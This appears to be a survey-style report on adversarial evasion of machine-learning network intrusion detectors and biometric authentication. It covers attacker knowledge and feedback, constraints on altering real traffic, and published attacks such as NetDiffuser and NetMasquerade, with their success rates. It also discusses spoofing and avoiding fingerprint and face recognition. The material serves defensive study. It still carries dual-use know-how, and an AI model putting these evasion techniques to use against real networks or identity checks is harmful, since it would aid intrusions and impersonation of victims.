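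They contrast this with an attack on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The filter ran on the user's computer, so researchers could build a web page, visit it and see whether the browser warned them, as often as they liked. The researchers worked out much of how the classifier operated and lowered the phishing score of one page from 0.99 to 0.45. A NIDS normally runs on a separate, controlled server, which rules out this kind of repeated testing.

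Researchers still disagree about how much an intruder can observe. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes NIDS as internal systems that outsiders can neither reach nor query. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) assumes an attacker who sees a yes-or-no decision or infers one from response time. They can both be right because some detectors sit in the traffic's path and block it, while others inspect a copy and don't affect delivery. Experiments with pass-or-block feedback, some of which needed only dozens of queries, therefore apply to detectors that block traffic.

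### Changing the numbers or changing the traffic

The fifth power, manipulation depth, separates attacks in the feature space from attacks in the problem space. Suppose a detector uses flow duration as a feature. A researcher can simulate a feature-space attack by changing the recorded duration from 12 seconds to 20. An intruder has to make the connection itself last 20 seconds, for instance by making the malware wait between messages. To change the number directly, the intruder would need control of the component that converts packets into features, which is about as hard to get as control of the detector.

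Researchers often simulate the attack in the feature space because it is much easier. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this if the researcher checks that the altered values are possible (a TCP packet, for example, cannot exceed 64 kilobytes), that related features are still consistent, and that the attack still works. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) is more critical, concluding from this literature that changing a feature vector directly reveals little about what an attacker can do on a real network.

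### The most realistic intruder

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the most realistic intruder alters real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. Such an attack requires few resources and only average skill. The least realistic attacks need full control of a commercial detector's training data or model, or work only in the feature space.

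An intruder with these limited, realistic powers can still do damage. In a 2019 experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, such an attacker altered the contents of packets and reduced the detection rate of strong classifiers from 99.9% to 70%. Apruzzese and colleagues consider a 2018 poisoning attack unrealistic because its attacker could read the whole training set, add to it and identify every feature. That attack cut accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%, so ranking attacks by the damage they did in experiments would put it first, even though it is less likely.

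Few of the studies that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed, which ran to March 2021, altered real traffic, and generous assumptions about the attacker are still common. *A No-Defense Defense* gives the attacker full access to the model, while acknowledging that this is highly unrealistic. It argues that a defence that works against such a strong attacker should also work against a weaker one. This is reasonable when the defence succeeds against a good simulated attack. If the defence fails, this does not show that a real intruder would get past it.

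*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also uses white-box attacks in the feature space, against neural networks. It limits each change to 0.1 on a normalised scale and describes this as a modest adjustment that an attacker could plausibly make. It does not guarantee that every change corresponds to possible traffic. Whether 0.1 is modest depends on the feature. If a scale from 0 to 1 represents durations from zero to one hour, a change of 0.1 is six minutes.

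### Where an impostor can attack

A biometric system has more parts that an attacker can reach, at least in principle. Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength*, outlined the potential security holes. Jain, in *Biometric Recognition*, lists the eight attacks they identified:

1. presenting a fake trait, such as an artificial finger, to the sensor
2. resubmitting biometric data that the attacker has intercepted
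3. replacing the feature extractor with a program that outputs features chosen in advance
4. replacing the genuine features with synthetic ones
5. replacing the matcher with a program that always gives high scores
6. changing, removing or adding templates in the database
7. altering data on the channels between the parts of the system
8. overriding the final decision.

A presentation attack presents a fake to the sensor, while an injection attack feeds in false biometric data behind the sensor, for instance by resubmitting a stolen recording. An attacker who can replace the matcher or override its decision doesn't need to fool a classifier, and neither does an intruder who has taken over a NIDS.

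*Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) reviews attacks on biometric systems by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), a thesis by Russu, who co-wrote that review, adds three points of attack to the original eight to cover systems that update their templates. It groups all eleven by location: the sensor, the channels, the software modules and the template database. The template poisoning that Roli and colleagues simulated starts at the sensor.

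The location of an attack largely determines how much the attacker must know. Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*, explain that attacks behind the sensor require access to the system's inner modules and usually specific knowledge of how they work. Defences against these attacks are mostly ordinary computer security measures, such as protecting the communication channels. An attack at the sensor requires neither inside access nor such knowledge, and a good photograph of the victim may be enough if the system does not check for fakes.

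### What an impostor knows about the victim

An impostor usually wants to be accepted as one particular person, so knowing about that person is more useful than knowing about the classifier. Much of this information may be public. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) state that biometric characteristics are not secrets, since someone can photograph a face, lift a fingerprint from an object or capture an iris with a high-resolution camera. Social media also expose people's faces and voices. The guidelines do not allow voice comparison for authentication.

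The quality of this knowledge varies. A cooperating victim can provide a nearly perfect impression of a finger, while a print left on a glass may be partial and smudged. An impostor can use a photograph from social media in place of the stored template, much as an attacker can use similar traffic in place of a detector's training data. The impostor, however, can often get the substitute without breaking into anything.

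Knowing how the matcher works still helps. Russu gives an example with a face system that stores n images of each user. If x is the feature vector of a submitted face and x_1 to x_n are those of the stored images, the score is the average similarity

s(x) = (1/n) [exp(−‖x − x_1‖) + … + exp(−‖x − x_n‖)]

where ‖x − x_i‖ is the distance between two vectors. The simulated impostor knows this formula and the feature extractor but does not have the stored images. Other photographs of the victim take their place in the formula, and the impostor looks for the face that maximises this estimated score. In the example, three photographs of the victim scored 0.52, 0.46 and 0.56 on their own, and the constructed face scored 0.63. With a threshold of 0.60, only the constructed face would get in. With a threshold of 0.50, two of the ordinary photographs would have been enough, and the extra knowledge would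 have been unnecessary. The example has a single victim, so it does not show how often the method would make a difference.

### An answer for every attempt

Users have to know whether a login worked, so an impostor always gets hard-label feedback, meaning the accept-or-reject decision. An attacker who can also see the matching score can use a hill-climbing attack, which submits slightly different inputs and keeps the changes that raise the score. Russu lists this among the attacks on the channels behind the sensor, and notes that rounding the score to hide small improvements has not been an effective defence. Attacks on other classifiers have succeeded with only hard-label feedback, so hiding the score completely may not be enough either.

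A limit on attempts restricts both kinds of search. After five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has an adequate check for fakes, NIST requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. The system must also disable biometric login after 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with the check. An impostor who used all 100 attempts would need at least 45 minutes and would get 100 answers. A network intruder has no fixed limit, but doesn't know which query will make an analyst investigate.

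The limits apply to repeated failures in one place. An impostor who would accept any account could make a few attempts on each of many accounts if the service compares biometrics centrally and accepts logins from anywhere. NIST recommends comparing biometrics on the user's device because attacks on a central system can reach a larger scale. It also requires a physical authenticator alongside the biometric, so an impostor would need the victim's phone or security key as well as a biometric match.

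### Traffic has to work, but a fake only has to pass

The main asymmetry between the two attackers is in the constraints on what they submit. Let z′ be the altered object, P the set of objects the attacker can produce, and φ the step that turns an object into features. The intruder's problem is to

minimise f(φ(z′)) subject to z′ ∈ P and z′ still carrying out the attack

where f is the detector's score. The impostor's problem is to

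maximise s(φ(z′), T) subject to z′ ∈ P

where T is the victim's template and s is the matching score. An intruder who is copying a large database out of the network can change the timing and the route, but the data still have to leave. Traffic that looks perfectly harmless because it no longer transfers anything is useless. A fake finger has no purpose besides getting the sensor and the matcher to accept it.

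A fake doesn't have to look real to a person. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues point out that unprotected face systems accept photographs that anyone would recognise as photographs. A guard standing next to the camera would remove many such fakes from P, which is one reason Ratha and colleagues were especially concerned about unattended, remote uses such as online shopping.

A perfect copy of a trait is an unusual adversarial example because the matcher makes no error in the usual sense. If a fake finger produces exactly the same image as the real one, φ gives the same features and s gives the same score. Retraining the matcher can't change this, because any matcher that rejected the fake would also reject the owner. The mistake is to conclude from the match that the owner is present, which is enough to defeat authentication when the biometric is the only check.

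Jain separates errors in which a matcher confuses two people from failures that an impostor causes on purpose. Better matching reduces the first kind but may do nothing about the second. To reject a perfect copy of a fingerprint, the system needs information that the matched image does not contain, for example from a second sensor that checks whether the finger is alive. Most fakes are imperfect, however, and a matcher accepts them only because its threshold has to tolerate the ordinary variation between two images of the same finger. The choice of matcher and threshold therefore still affects whether these fakes are accepted.

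Intruders can benefit from the same effect when a hostile flow and a harmless one have identical statistics. But they have to produce those statistics with traffic that still works, which may be impossible.

### Passing as someone else and avoiding recognition

Someone who wants to avoid recognition needs a low score against their own template, and against everyone else's too if the system searches a watchlist. Adler (2007) describes people who change their make-up, facial hair or glasses, or cut or abrade their fingertips, to avoid recognition. It treats spoofing as a step for attackers prepared to try harder.

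A person avoiding recognition needs no information about a victim, and many different appearances would work. They only have to leave the small region of feature space around their own template without entering the region around someone else's, whereas an impersonator has to reach the region around one particular template. But the person avoiding recognition may get no feedback, because a watchlist camera normally alerts its operator and not the person in front of it. Their position is much like that of a network intruder who doesn't know whether an alert has reached the console.

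The two goals also require different measurements. FAR and SFAR measure how often the system wrongly accepts one person as another. A test of avoidance has to measure how often the system misses enrolled people who have altered their appearance. A low threshold catches more of these people but makes impersonation easier, so no single setting gives the best protection against both. The alteration may also be temporary. Bolle, Connell and Ratha observe in *System and method for distorting a biometric for transactions* that worn-away fingerprint ridges grow back in the same pattern.

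### Why a stolen trait stays stolen

Because fingerprints are permanent, a person cannot replace one that has been copied. Bolle and colleagues contrast this with a stolen credit card number, which the bank can cancel and reissue. The person can switch to one of nine other fingers, but has only one face. If they use the same finger for a building, a computer and a cash machine, one copy may work for all three. An organisation can retrain or replace a NIDS that has been evaded. The operator of a biometric system can also update its software, but cannot change its users' fingerprints or faces.

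Their patent proposes a partial remedy called cancelable biometrics. The system distorts the biometric signal in a repeatable way and stores only the distorted version. If someone steals it, the system cancels it and enrols the user again with a different distortion. If the distortion can't be reversed, the thief can't recover the original trait from the stolen data. Ratha, Connell and colleagues developed several such schemes for fingerprints in *Cancelable biometrics*. However, NIST still described the availability of template protection as limited in 2025.

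The remedy protects against theft of the stored template but does little against a copy of the trait itself. A fake finger goes through the new distortion just as the real one does, so it also matches the new template. Once a trait has been copied, the defender has to detect the fake or require something else, such as the physical authenticator.

### The attackers side by side

The table shows the typical position of each attacker, assuming that none of them has taken over the system itself.

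| | Network intruder | Impostor at a login | Person avoiding a watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Have hostile traffic classified as harmless | Match one chosen person | Match nobody on the list |
| Starting point | Control of a computer inside the network | A copy of the victim's trait, and often the victim's device | Their own face or fingers |
| Training data or templates | Usually no access | No access to templates, but often similar images of the victim | No access to templates, but full access to their own trait |
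| Features and model | A good guess at some features, little about the model | Usually little, and little may be enough | Usually little, and little may be enough |
| Feedback | Usually none, unless the system blocks traffic automatically | Accept or reject after every attempt, rarely a score | Usually none, unless someone intervenes |
| Limit on attempts | No fixed number, but every query risks an alarm | Under NIST's guidelines, 50 or 100 consecutive failures | No fixed number, but every appearance risks a match |
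| What the attacker can change | Traffic from the computers they control | What they present to the sensor | Their own appearance |
| What the altered input must still do | Carry out the attack | Nothing beyond being accepted | Nothing beyond escaping a match |
| What the defender can replace afterwards | The detector and its training data | The template, the software and the device, but not the trait | The software and the stored images |

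## How can hostile traffic be altered and still do its work?

An intruder can pad packets, split them, delay them or send extra ones, and the attack will often still work. But each of these changes affects several of the statistics that a flow-based detector measures, so the intruder can't set them one at a time. Experiments that edit flow records instead of the traffic itself ignore this constraint, so their success rates can be much too high.

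### One extra packet changes five numbers

Take a flow of four packets with sizes of 100, 200, 100 and 600 bytes. Their mean size is 250 bytes. Suppose that a very simple detector computes the score

f = 1 − 0.002 × mean + 0.0005 × maximum

and raises an alarm at 0.6 or above. The flow scores 0.8. Raising the mean to 400 would lower the score to 0.5 if nothing else changed, and the table compares three ways of doing it.

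| Change | Packets | Total bytes | Mean | Maximum | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1,000 | 250 | 600 | 206 | 0.80 |
| Edit the mean in the flow record | 4 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 206 | 0.50 |
| Send an extra packet of 1,000 bytes | 5 | 2,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 352 | 0.70 |
| Add 150 bytes to every packet | 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 750 | 206 | 0.58 |

The edited record gets past the detector, but no traffic could produce it, because four packets totaling 1,000 bytes always have a mean of 250. The extra packet gives the right mean, but it also raises the maximum, and the alarm still goes off. Padding every packet works if the receiving program ignores the padding and the intruder sends all four packets. If the 600-byte packet is the server's reply, the intruder can't pad it.

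The example also shows why distance in feature space is a poor measure of effort. Changing only the mean, from 250 to 251, is a tiny step in feature space, but it is impossible. Sending one more packet is easy, and it doubles the total and changes four other features. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) notes that some defences guarantee a correct answer only for inputs within a fixed distance of a known input, and that a few inserted packets can take a flow beyond that distance. A guarantee that covers a certain number of inserted packets may be more useful.

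### Four constraints on a real alteration

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out the conditions an attack on real objects must satisfy. Their main examples are programs and images, but the conditions also apply to traffic. Turning a feature vector back into an object is difficult because a given vector may correspond to many objects or to none. They call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

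They give four constraints:

- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make to the object. An intruder may be able to add packets to a flow but not to remove the server's replies.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this through a set of tests that the altered object must pass. For stolen data, a test could check that the whole file arrived.
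- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the alteration survives any automatic processing before the classifier sees the object.
- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it, such as an analyst following up an alert.

Preprocessing can weaken an attack by accident. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that altered traffic lost some of its effect after being saved as packet files and read back in.

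Meeting the constraints usually changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If x is the original feature vector, δ the change the attacker wants and η the side effects, the altered object z′ has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

When the intruder sends the extra packet, δ is the rise of 150 in the mean, and η contains the changes to the packet count, total, maximum and standard deviation. These side effects can help or hurt the attacker. Here the higher maximum added 0.2 to the score and spoiled the attack. For software, attackers generally can't calculate η in advance, so they have to try changes and see how the features change. Side effects may also undo an attack that only just crosses the threshold in feature space, which is another reason to aim for a comfortable margin.

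Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a successful attack in feature space is necessary for an attack with a real object. It is sufficient only if the attacker also knows a way to produce every permitted change in the features. A feature-space test is therefore better at ruling attacks out than at showing that they are possible. Even ruling them out requires a thorough search and a set of permitted changes that includes everything the intruder could do to the traffic. A cap on distance can exclude some of those changes, as with the extra packet.

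The constraints don't necessarily protect a classifier. Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on about 170,000 Android apps, assuming an attacker who knew everything about the malware detector. They inserted code from harmless apps into malicious ones, where it never ran. Except when their tool crashed, they could alter every malicious app the detector had caught so that it evaded detection and still worked, usually within minutes. They were equally successful against a hardened detector, though it forced them to change more features. Apps have plenty of room for unused code, but traffic probably has less room for padding, which takes time to send and which the other end has to tolerate.

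### Mimicry and blending

The idea of disguising an attack without breaking it is older than most research on adversarial examples. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto described mimicry attacks on detectors that watch the requests a program makes to its operating system. An intruder who knows which sequences of requests look normal can add harmless requests to a hostile sequence until it looks normal too.

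Prahlad Fogla and colleagues applied a similar idea to network payloads in 2006. In their polymorphic blending attacks, the intruder encodes the hostile content and adds filler so that the payload's byte frequencies resemble those of the target's normal traffic. These attacks target detectors like the byte-histogram model in Biggio and colleagues' poisoning experiment. Both kinds of attack require some knowledge of what the detector treats as normal, and both must leave the hostile part intact.

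### Which features can a sender control?

Researchers who work with flow records can get closer to real traffic by limiting which features an attack may change. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) sorts features into those a sender can change directly, those the sender can only influence, and those outside the sender's control. Earlier work had called for realistic changes but did not specify which flow features belonged in which group.

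*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) assumed that attackers control what their own computer sends and when, but not how the victim answers. This left 42 of 82 features open to change, including the sizes and timing of outgoing packets. Server replies and protocol fields stayed fixed. After each change, the procedure clipped values to the range in the training data, rounded features that must be whole numbers, and put each minimum, mean and maximum back in the right order.

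Zaro also expressed the limit on changes in ordinary units. A limit of 0.2 on the model's logarithmic scale lets the attack multiply a typical feature by about 1.9. A limit of 0.5 allows a factor of about 5, which Zaro treated as a stress test rather than a realistic attack. With limits up to 0.2 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the four detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered flows under the strongest attack tried. The detection rates of the two decision-tree detectors hardly changed, and an exact search for evading inputs confirmed their results. A neural network had the lowest detection rate under attack, and it fell to 80.3% when Zaro trained the network on earlier traffic and tested it on later traffic.

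These figures cover disguised versions of attacks that the detectors had been trained on. Zaro also removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and tested the detectors on that family. Average detection fell to 76.2% for the best model and 22.8% for the worst. At least on these data, an intruder would gain more by using a new type of attack than by moderately disguising a known one.

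A flow can have no impossible values and still be one that an attacker could not produce. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves the features of a hostile flow towards the average of benign flows and corrects results such as negative byte counts or fractional packets. The paper acknowledges that an attacker still might not be able to produce the altered flow. At full strength, all hostile flows end up with the same values in the altered features, whatever the attack. A traffic flood and slow password guessing could then have almost the same record, though it is hard to see how one pattern of traffic could do both.

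### NetDiffuser

Some defenders put a filter in front of the detector to remove inputs that look altered. In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to get past such filters by keeping altered flow records statistically close to real ones.

Kumar and colleagues' method first decides which features to change. It calculates the correlation r between every pair of features and converts it into a distance, √(2(1 − r)), so that two perfectly correlated features are at distance zero. A clustering algorithm then groups features that lie close together. The attack perturbs only the ungrouped features, which they call "discrete."

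The second part is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The attack adds noise to a real flow record and lets the model remove it gradually. After each step, the attack changes the discrete features in the direction that increases the detector's error. The next step pulls the record back towards realistic values. This is a white-box attack, though Kumar and colleagues expect that attackers could use a substitute model in place of the detector.

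They compared the method with three standard attacks that also follow the detector's gradient. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every feature by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error. The others, PGD and ACG, use many steps. The targets were four neural networks, two of them convolutional and two of a simpler type with one or five hidden layers. Kumar and colleagues used three public data sets:

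- UNSW-NB15, with 39 features, of which the attack changed 16
- CICIDS2017, with 77 features, of which it changed 30
- CICDDoS2019, with 78 features, of which it changed 27.

The next table gives the accuracy of the network with one hidden layer under FGSM and under the NetDiffuser version of FGSM. The filter is MANDA, which already existed.

| Data set | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, with filter | NetDiffuser | NetDiffuser, with filter |
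|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 89.12% | 16.43% | 62.23% | 65.71% | 46.84% |
| CICIDS2017 | 95.30% | 5.59% | 70.96% | 70.10% | 70.29% |
| CICDDoS2019 | 99.77% | 1.27% | 84.19% | 94.91% | 82.80% |

Without the filter, FGSM did far more damage. With it, NetDiffuser did more, though on two of the data sets the difference was tiny. Kumar and colleagues report only the filtered comparison as the attack success rate, which they define as

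(accuracy before the attack − accuracy after filtering) / accuracy before the attack

On UNSW-NB15, this formula gives a success rate of 47.45% for NetDiffuser and 30.18% for FGSM. Without the filter, the same formula would give 26% and 82%, reversing the ranking. The filter lowered accuracy against NetDiffuser on this data set, so part of the attack's measured success comes from the defence. Accuracy also counts mistakes on harmless traffic, so the success rate is not the share of intrusions that got through.

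NetDiffuser had the higher filtered success rate for every network and data set, by between almost nothing and about 30 percentage points. On CICDDoS2019, for example, the rate against the network with five hidden layers rose from 5.58% to 35.51%. A second filter, Artifact, did worse than MANDA. On UNSW-NB15, it separated FGSM's records from clean ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9985, but the area for NetDiffuser's records was 0.5021, about the same as guessing.

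These results are good evidence that a filter trained to spot crude alterations can miss subtler ones, but weaker evidence about what intruders can do, because the attack produces flow records, not packets. Kumar and colleagues compared the records with real data statistically and inspected some by hand, but statistical resemblance does not guarantee that the numbers in a record are consistent with each other. For example, they class the size of the smallest outgoing packet as a discrete feature. They concede that changing it can affect the mean, but argue that the correlation is weak enough for their purposes. In the flow of four packets above, though, raising the minimum from 100 to 150 bytes means padding two packets, which necessarily raises the mean by 25 bytes. The mean of a single flow still depends on its minimum in this way, even if the two are weakly correlated across the data set.

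### One perturbation for every flow

Alternatively, the attacker can write the arithmetic into the attack. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a universal perturbation, a single set of changes that the attacker can prepare in advance and add to every hostile flow.

One attack divides 76 flow features into three groups. It can change five directly: the packet and byte counts in each direction, and the duration. It recalculates eight more from these five. For instance, outgoing packets per second is the number of outgoing packets divided by the duration. The remaining 63 stay fixed.

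The target was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each correct answer. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 607,498 flows from the CICIDS2018 data set and tested it on 388,360, of which 147,657 were hostile. It classified 99.78% of the test flows correctly. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the model and could change features by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

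Under these constraints, the basic universal perturbation made the detector miss about 40% of hostile flows at the highest budgets. FGSM and its iterative version, BIM, did about as well, although both calculate a separate change for each flow. An improved universal perturbation was instead optimized to largely determine the network's output, whatever flow it was added to. At a budget of 0.03, it made the detector miss about 90% of hostile flows and lowered overall accuracy to around 65%.

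The constraints are stricter than NetDiffuser's in one respect, because the recalculated features always agree with the five that the attack changes. But the list of eight formulas is incomplete. For example, it omits the average gap between packets, which equals the duration divided by one less than the number of packets. If the attack changes the duration and leaves that gap fixed, the record is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker set the number and size of packets coming back from the other end, which Zaro's rule forbids. This would be reasonable if the intruder controlled both ends of the connection, as when malware contacts the intruder's own server, but much less so for an attack on somebody else's server.

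### Success with and without constraints

Zhang and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM with and without their constraints, and the constraints cut BIM's effect by more than half.

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD, an older collection of network connections. They checked whether the altered records obeyed basic rules. For example, a connection can't be partly TCP and partly UDP, its service has to run over its protocol, and a binary feature has to be either 0 or 1.

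Grini and colleagues found that up to 80.3% of the altered records broke the rules for valid traffic. When they kept only the valid records, the severity of most attacks fell by between 52.49% and 99.84%. FGSM, PGD and BIM did poorly because they tend to change every feature. JSMA, which changes only a few features, was the most practical of the seven attacks. Against a convolutional network, four of the attacks produced no valid records.

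Both comparisons show that ignoring constraints can greatly exaggerate the danger. But the attacks came from research on images, and the researchers restricted them or discarded their invalid results. An attack designed for the constraints may do better, so the comparisons don't show that detectors are safe from attacks that respect them. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, BIM never made the detector miss much more than 40% of hostile flows under the constraints, while the improved universal perturbation reached 90%. Kumar and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Ryan Sheatsley and others adapted JSMA to network features and found that the constraints did not make detectors significantly more robust.

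Protection therefore depends on the detector and the permitted changes as well as the attack. Zaro's tree-based detectors resisted evasion well even when the search was exact, while Zhang and colleagues' network resisted poorly even though the attack could change only five features freely.

### Results that apply only to the model

A feature-space experiment can still be useful if it is described accurately. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested an evasion attack on TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two models that learn in advance how to classify tables of data and then need only some labelled examples to handle a new task. It also tested XGBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees. The attack could change every feature and did not have to follow protocol rules or preserve dependencies between features. The paper calls the result "model-space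 vulnerability" and states that it does not establish that an attacker could produce the traffic.

They also compared the attack with random noise of the same size, a useful check that many studies leave out. On CICIDS2017, with a small budget of 0.05, the attack changed TabICL's answer 35.1 percentage points more often than noise did. At a budget of 0.5, the attack's success rate was still high but only 0.6 points above that of noise, so most of that success came from the model's general fragility. On N-BaIoT, a collection of traffic from household devices, the attack's advantage over noise on TabICL instead grew from 0.1 points to 51.4 as the budget increased.

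Nassiri and colleagues can therefore say that a well-chosen change can cross these models' decision boundaries. They leave to future work the question of how many altered records correspond to possible traffic.

### Changing the packets and letting the features follow

The most direct way to preserve the dependencies between features is to alter the traffic first and then compute the features from it. All the features then change as they would in a real network, including those that change only as a side effect.

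*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* alters only the timing of hostile traffic. Many detectors for industrial networks divide time into windows and compute statistics for each one. If a window ends at 10 seconds, delaying a packet from 9.9 to 10.1 seconds moves it into the next window and changes the statistics of both. The simulated attacker shifts packets across such boundaries without changing their contents or order, and keeps each shift within the flow's normal variation in timing.

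The timing attack lowered detection for flows with enough packets to redistribute and had almost no effect on other traffic. An attack that repeatedly queried the detector succeeded more often. The timing attack needed no queries, but the intruder had to estimate the windows' length and starting point. Shifting packets preserves an attack's purpose only if the attack can tolerate the delay, which is more likely for a slow transfer of stolen files than for an exploit that depends on exact timing.

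## Can an attacker evade a traffic detector without seeing inside it?

In experiments, attackers who knew nothing about a detector's model or training data have got more than 90% of their hostile flows past it. Without that knowledge, an attacker can train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the detector, and develop the attack against it. If the detector blocks traffic, the attacker can also learn from which flows get through. An attacker with no surrogate or feedback can still reshape hostile traffic to look harmless and hope it passes.

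### Attacking a surrogate

Let f be the detector's score, t its alarm threshold and g the surrogate's score. The attacker looks for a permitted alteration x′ that makes g(x′) as low as possible, then sends the result to the real network. The attack transfers if f(x′) is below t. Because the attacker has full access to g, any white-box method can be used, and the defender sees nothing until the search is over. The attack depends on f and g being similar. Models trained on similar traffic with similar features tend to learn similar boundaries, but the detector may still flag traffic that the surrogate misses.

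Some experiments make the surrogate resemble the detector by training both on the same data set. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, criticise a 2024 study for calling such an attack black-box. Even a good surrogate may not be enough. Zaro's detectors largely withstood a set of attacks that included some transferred from an independently trained neural network.

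An attacker can use the detector's pass-or-block answers to train the surrogate to imitate its decisions, but has to send queries to get those answers. Yan and others did this in 2024 and, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, evaded eight detectors with an average success rate above 75%.

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tests transfer in detail, against a censor rather than an intrusion detector. The censor classifies an encrypted connection from its first 30 packets. The evader tries to disguise blocked traffic, such as an internet call, as one particular permitted application. A program on the user's side and a relay beyond the censor can pad and delay packets, but cannot shrink, reorder, add or remove them. Padding can add at most 30% to the bytes, and delays can add at most 50% to the duration. The evader never queries the censor and trains on different flows from the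 censor's, though both sets come from the same network.

The surrogate in the main test was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, as was one of the four censors. The other three censors were quite different classifiers. On traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), the attack made the censors assign the attacker's chosen label to 82.0% of flows on average. Random padding and delays under the same limits did so for 3.8%.

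In that test, however, the evasion program had access to all 30 packets before it altered the first, so Wu and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. When the program had to finalize each packet before receiving the next, its success rate fell to 33.2%. On mobile phone traffic, the rate fell from 81.8% to 5.6%.

An intruder's task is easier than imitating one application, because any traffic that looks harmless will do. The share of flows that the censors put in any wrong class fell less, from 90.1% to 56.3% on the VPN traffic and from 89.7% to 41.9% on the mobile traffic. But that class is not always harmless. The method also needs a cooperating computer at the other end of the connection, which an intruder does not always have.

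### Learning from blocked traffic

The NetMasquerade attack uses feedback from the detector. Zixuan Liu and colleagues presented it in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026.

The attacker wants the detector to classify hostile flows as harmless while those flows still serve their purpose. The attacker does not know the model, its parameters, its features or its training data, but has public recordings of ordinary traffic and can observe whether the detector blocked an attempt. The attacker also controls a botnet outside the victim's network, and can change the delays between packets and insert extra packets that play no part in the attack. The sizes and contents of the attack's own packets stay the same.

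The first component is a model of harmless traffic called Traffic-BERT. It adapts BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words missing from a text. Here each "word" is a packet, described by its size and the delay since the previous packet. The model learns to predict a hidden 15% of the packets in a flow from the rest, using sizes and delays to help predict each other. Liu and colleagues trained it on more than a million flows from a public archive of internet backbone traffic. The trained model can suggest a delay or an extra packet that would be ordinary at a given point in a flow.

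The second component, a reinforcement learning agent, decides where to make the change. At each step, it picks either a packet to delay differently or a place for an extra packet, and Traffic-BERT supplies the values. The agent then learns whether the altered traffic passed and receives the reward

r = r_E + βr_D + γr_M

Here r_E is the increase in the share of the flow's original packets that get past the detector. r_D is −1 at every step, which penalizes each change. r_M depends on the purpose of the attack, and β and γ are small weights. Suppose a change gets 30 more packets of a 100-packet flow through, and β is 0.05. Leaving r_M aside, the reward is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If a change gets no more packets through, the reward is −0.05, so the agent learns to make few changes.

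Liu and colleagues call r_M an effectiveness penalty. For a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, it is based on the sending rate, so the agent loses reward if its delays slow the flood. In the two floods they tested, the distribution of bandwidth barely changed. For attacks that do their harm through the payload, r_M can be zero because the payload stays intact. This is a weaker safeguard because it depends on the attack still working with different timing.

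Once trained, the agent estimates when a flow is ready to send, so it needs feedback only during preparation. Preparation took about an hour on the researchers' equipment, after 75 hours of training Traffic-BERT.

### Results against six detectors

The targets were three systems based on conventional machine learning (Whisper, FlowLens and NetBeacon) and three based on neural networks. One neural network took packet sizes and delays directly as input, and another used flow statistics from the program CICFlowMeter. The third was Kitsune, an anomaly detector trained only on harmless traffic. The 12 kinds of hostile traffic included scans, floods, botnets and encrypted web attacks.

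The table gives the average share of hostile flows that evaded each detector. The random attack changes delays and adds packets without learning anything. Amoeba, an earlier attack designed to evade censorship, also uses reinforcement learning.

| Detector | Random changes | Amoeba | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 52.2% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| FlowLens | 52.9% | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| NetBeacon | 39.2% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
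| Network using sizes and delays | 44.9% | 80.3% | 97.8% |
| Network using CICFlowMeter | 50.3% | 79.7% | 96.3% |
| Kitsune | 41.6% | 65.0% | 91.8% |

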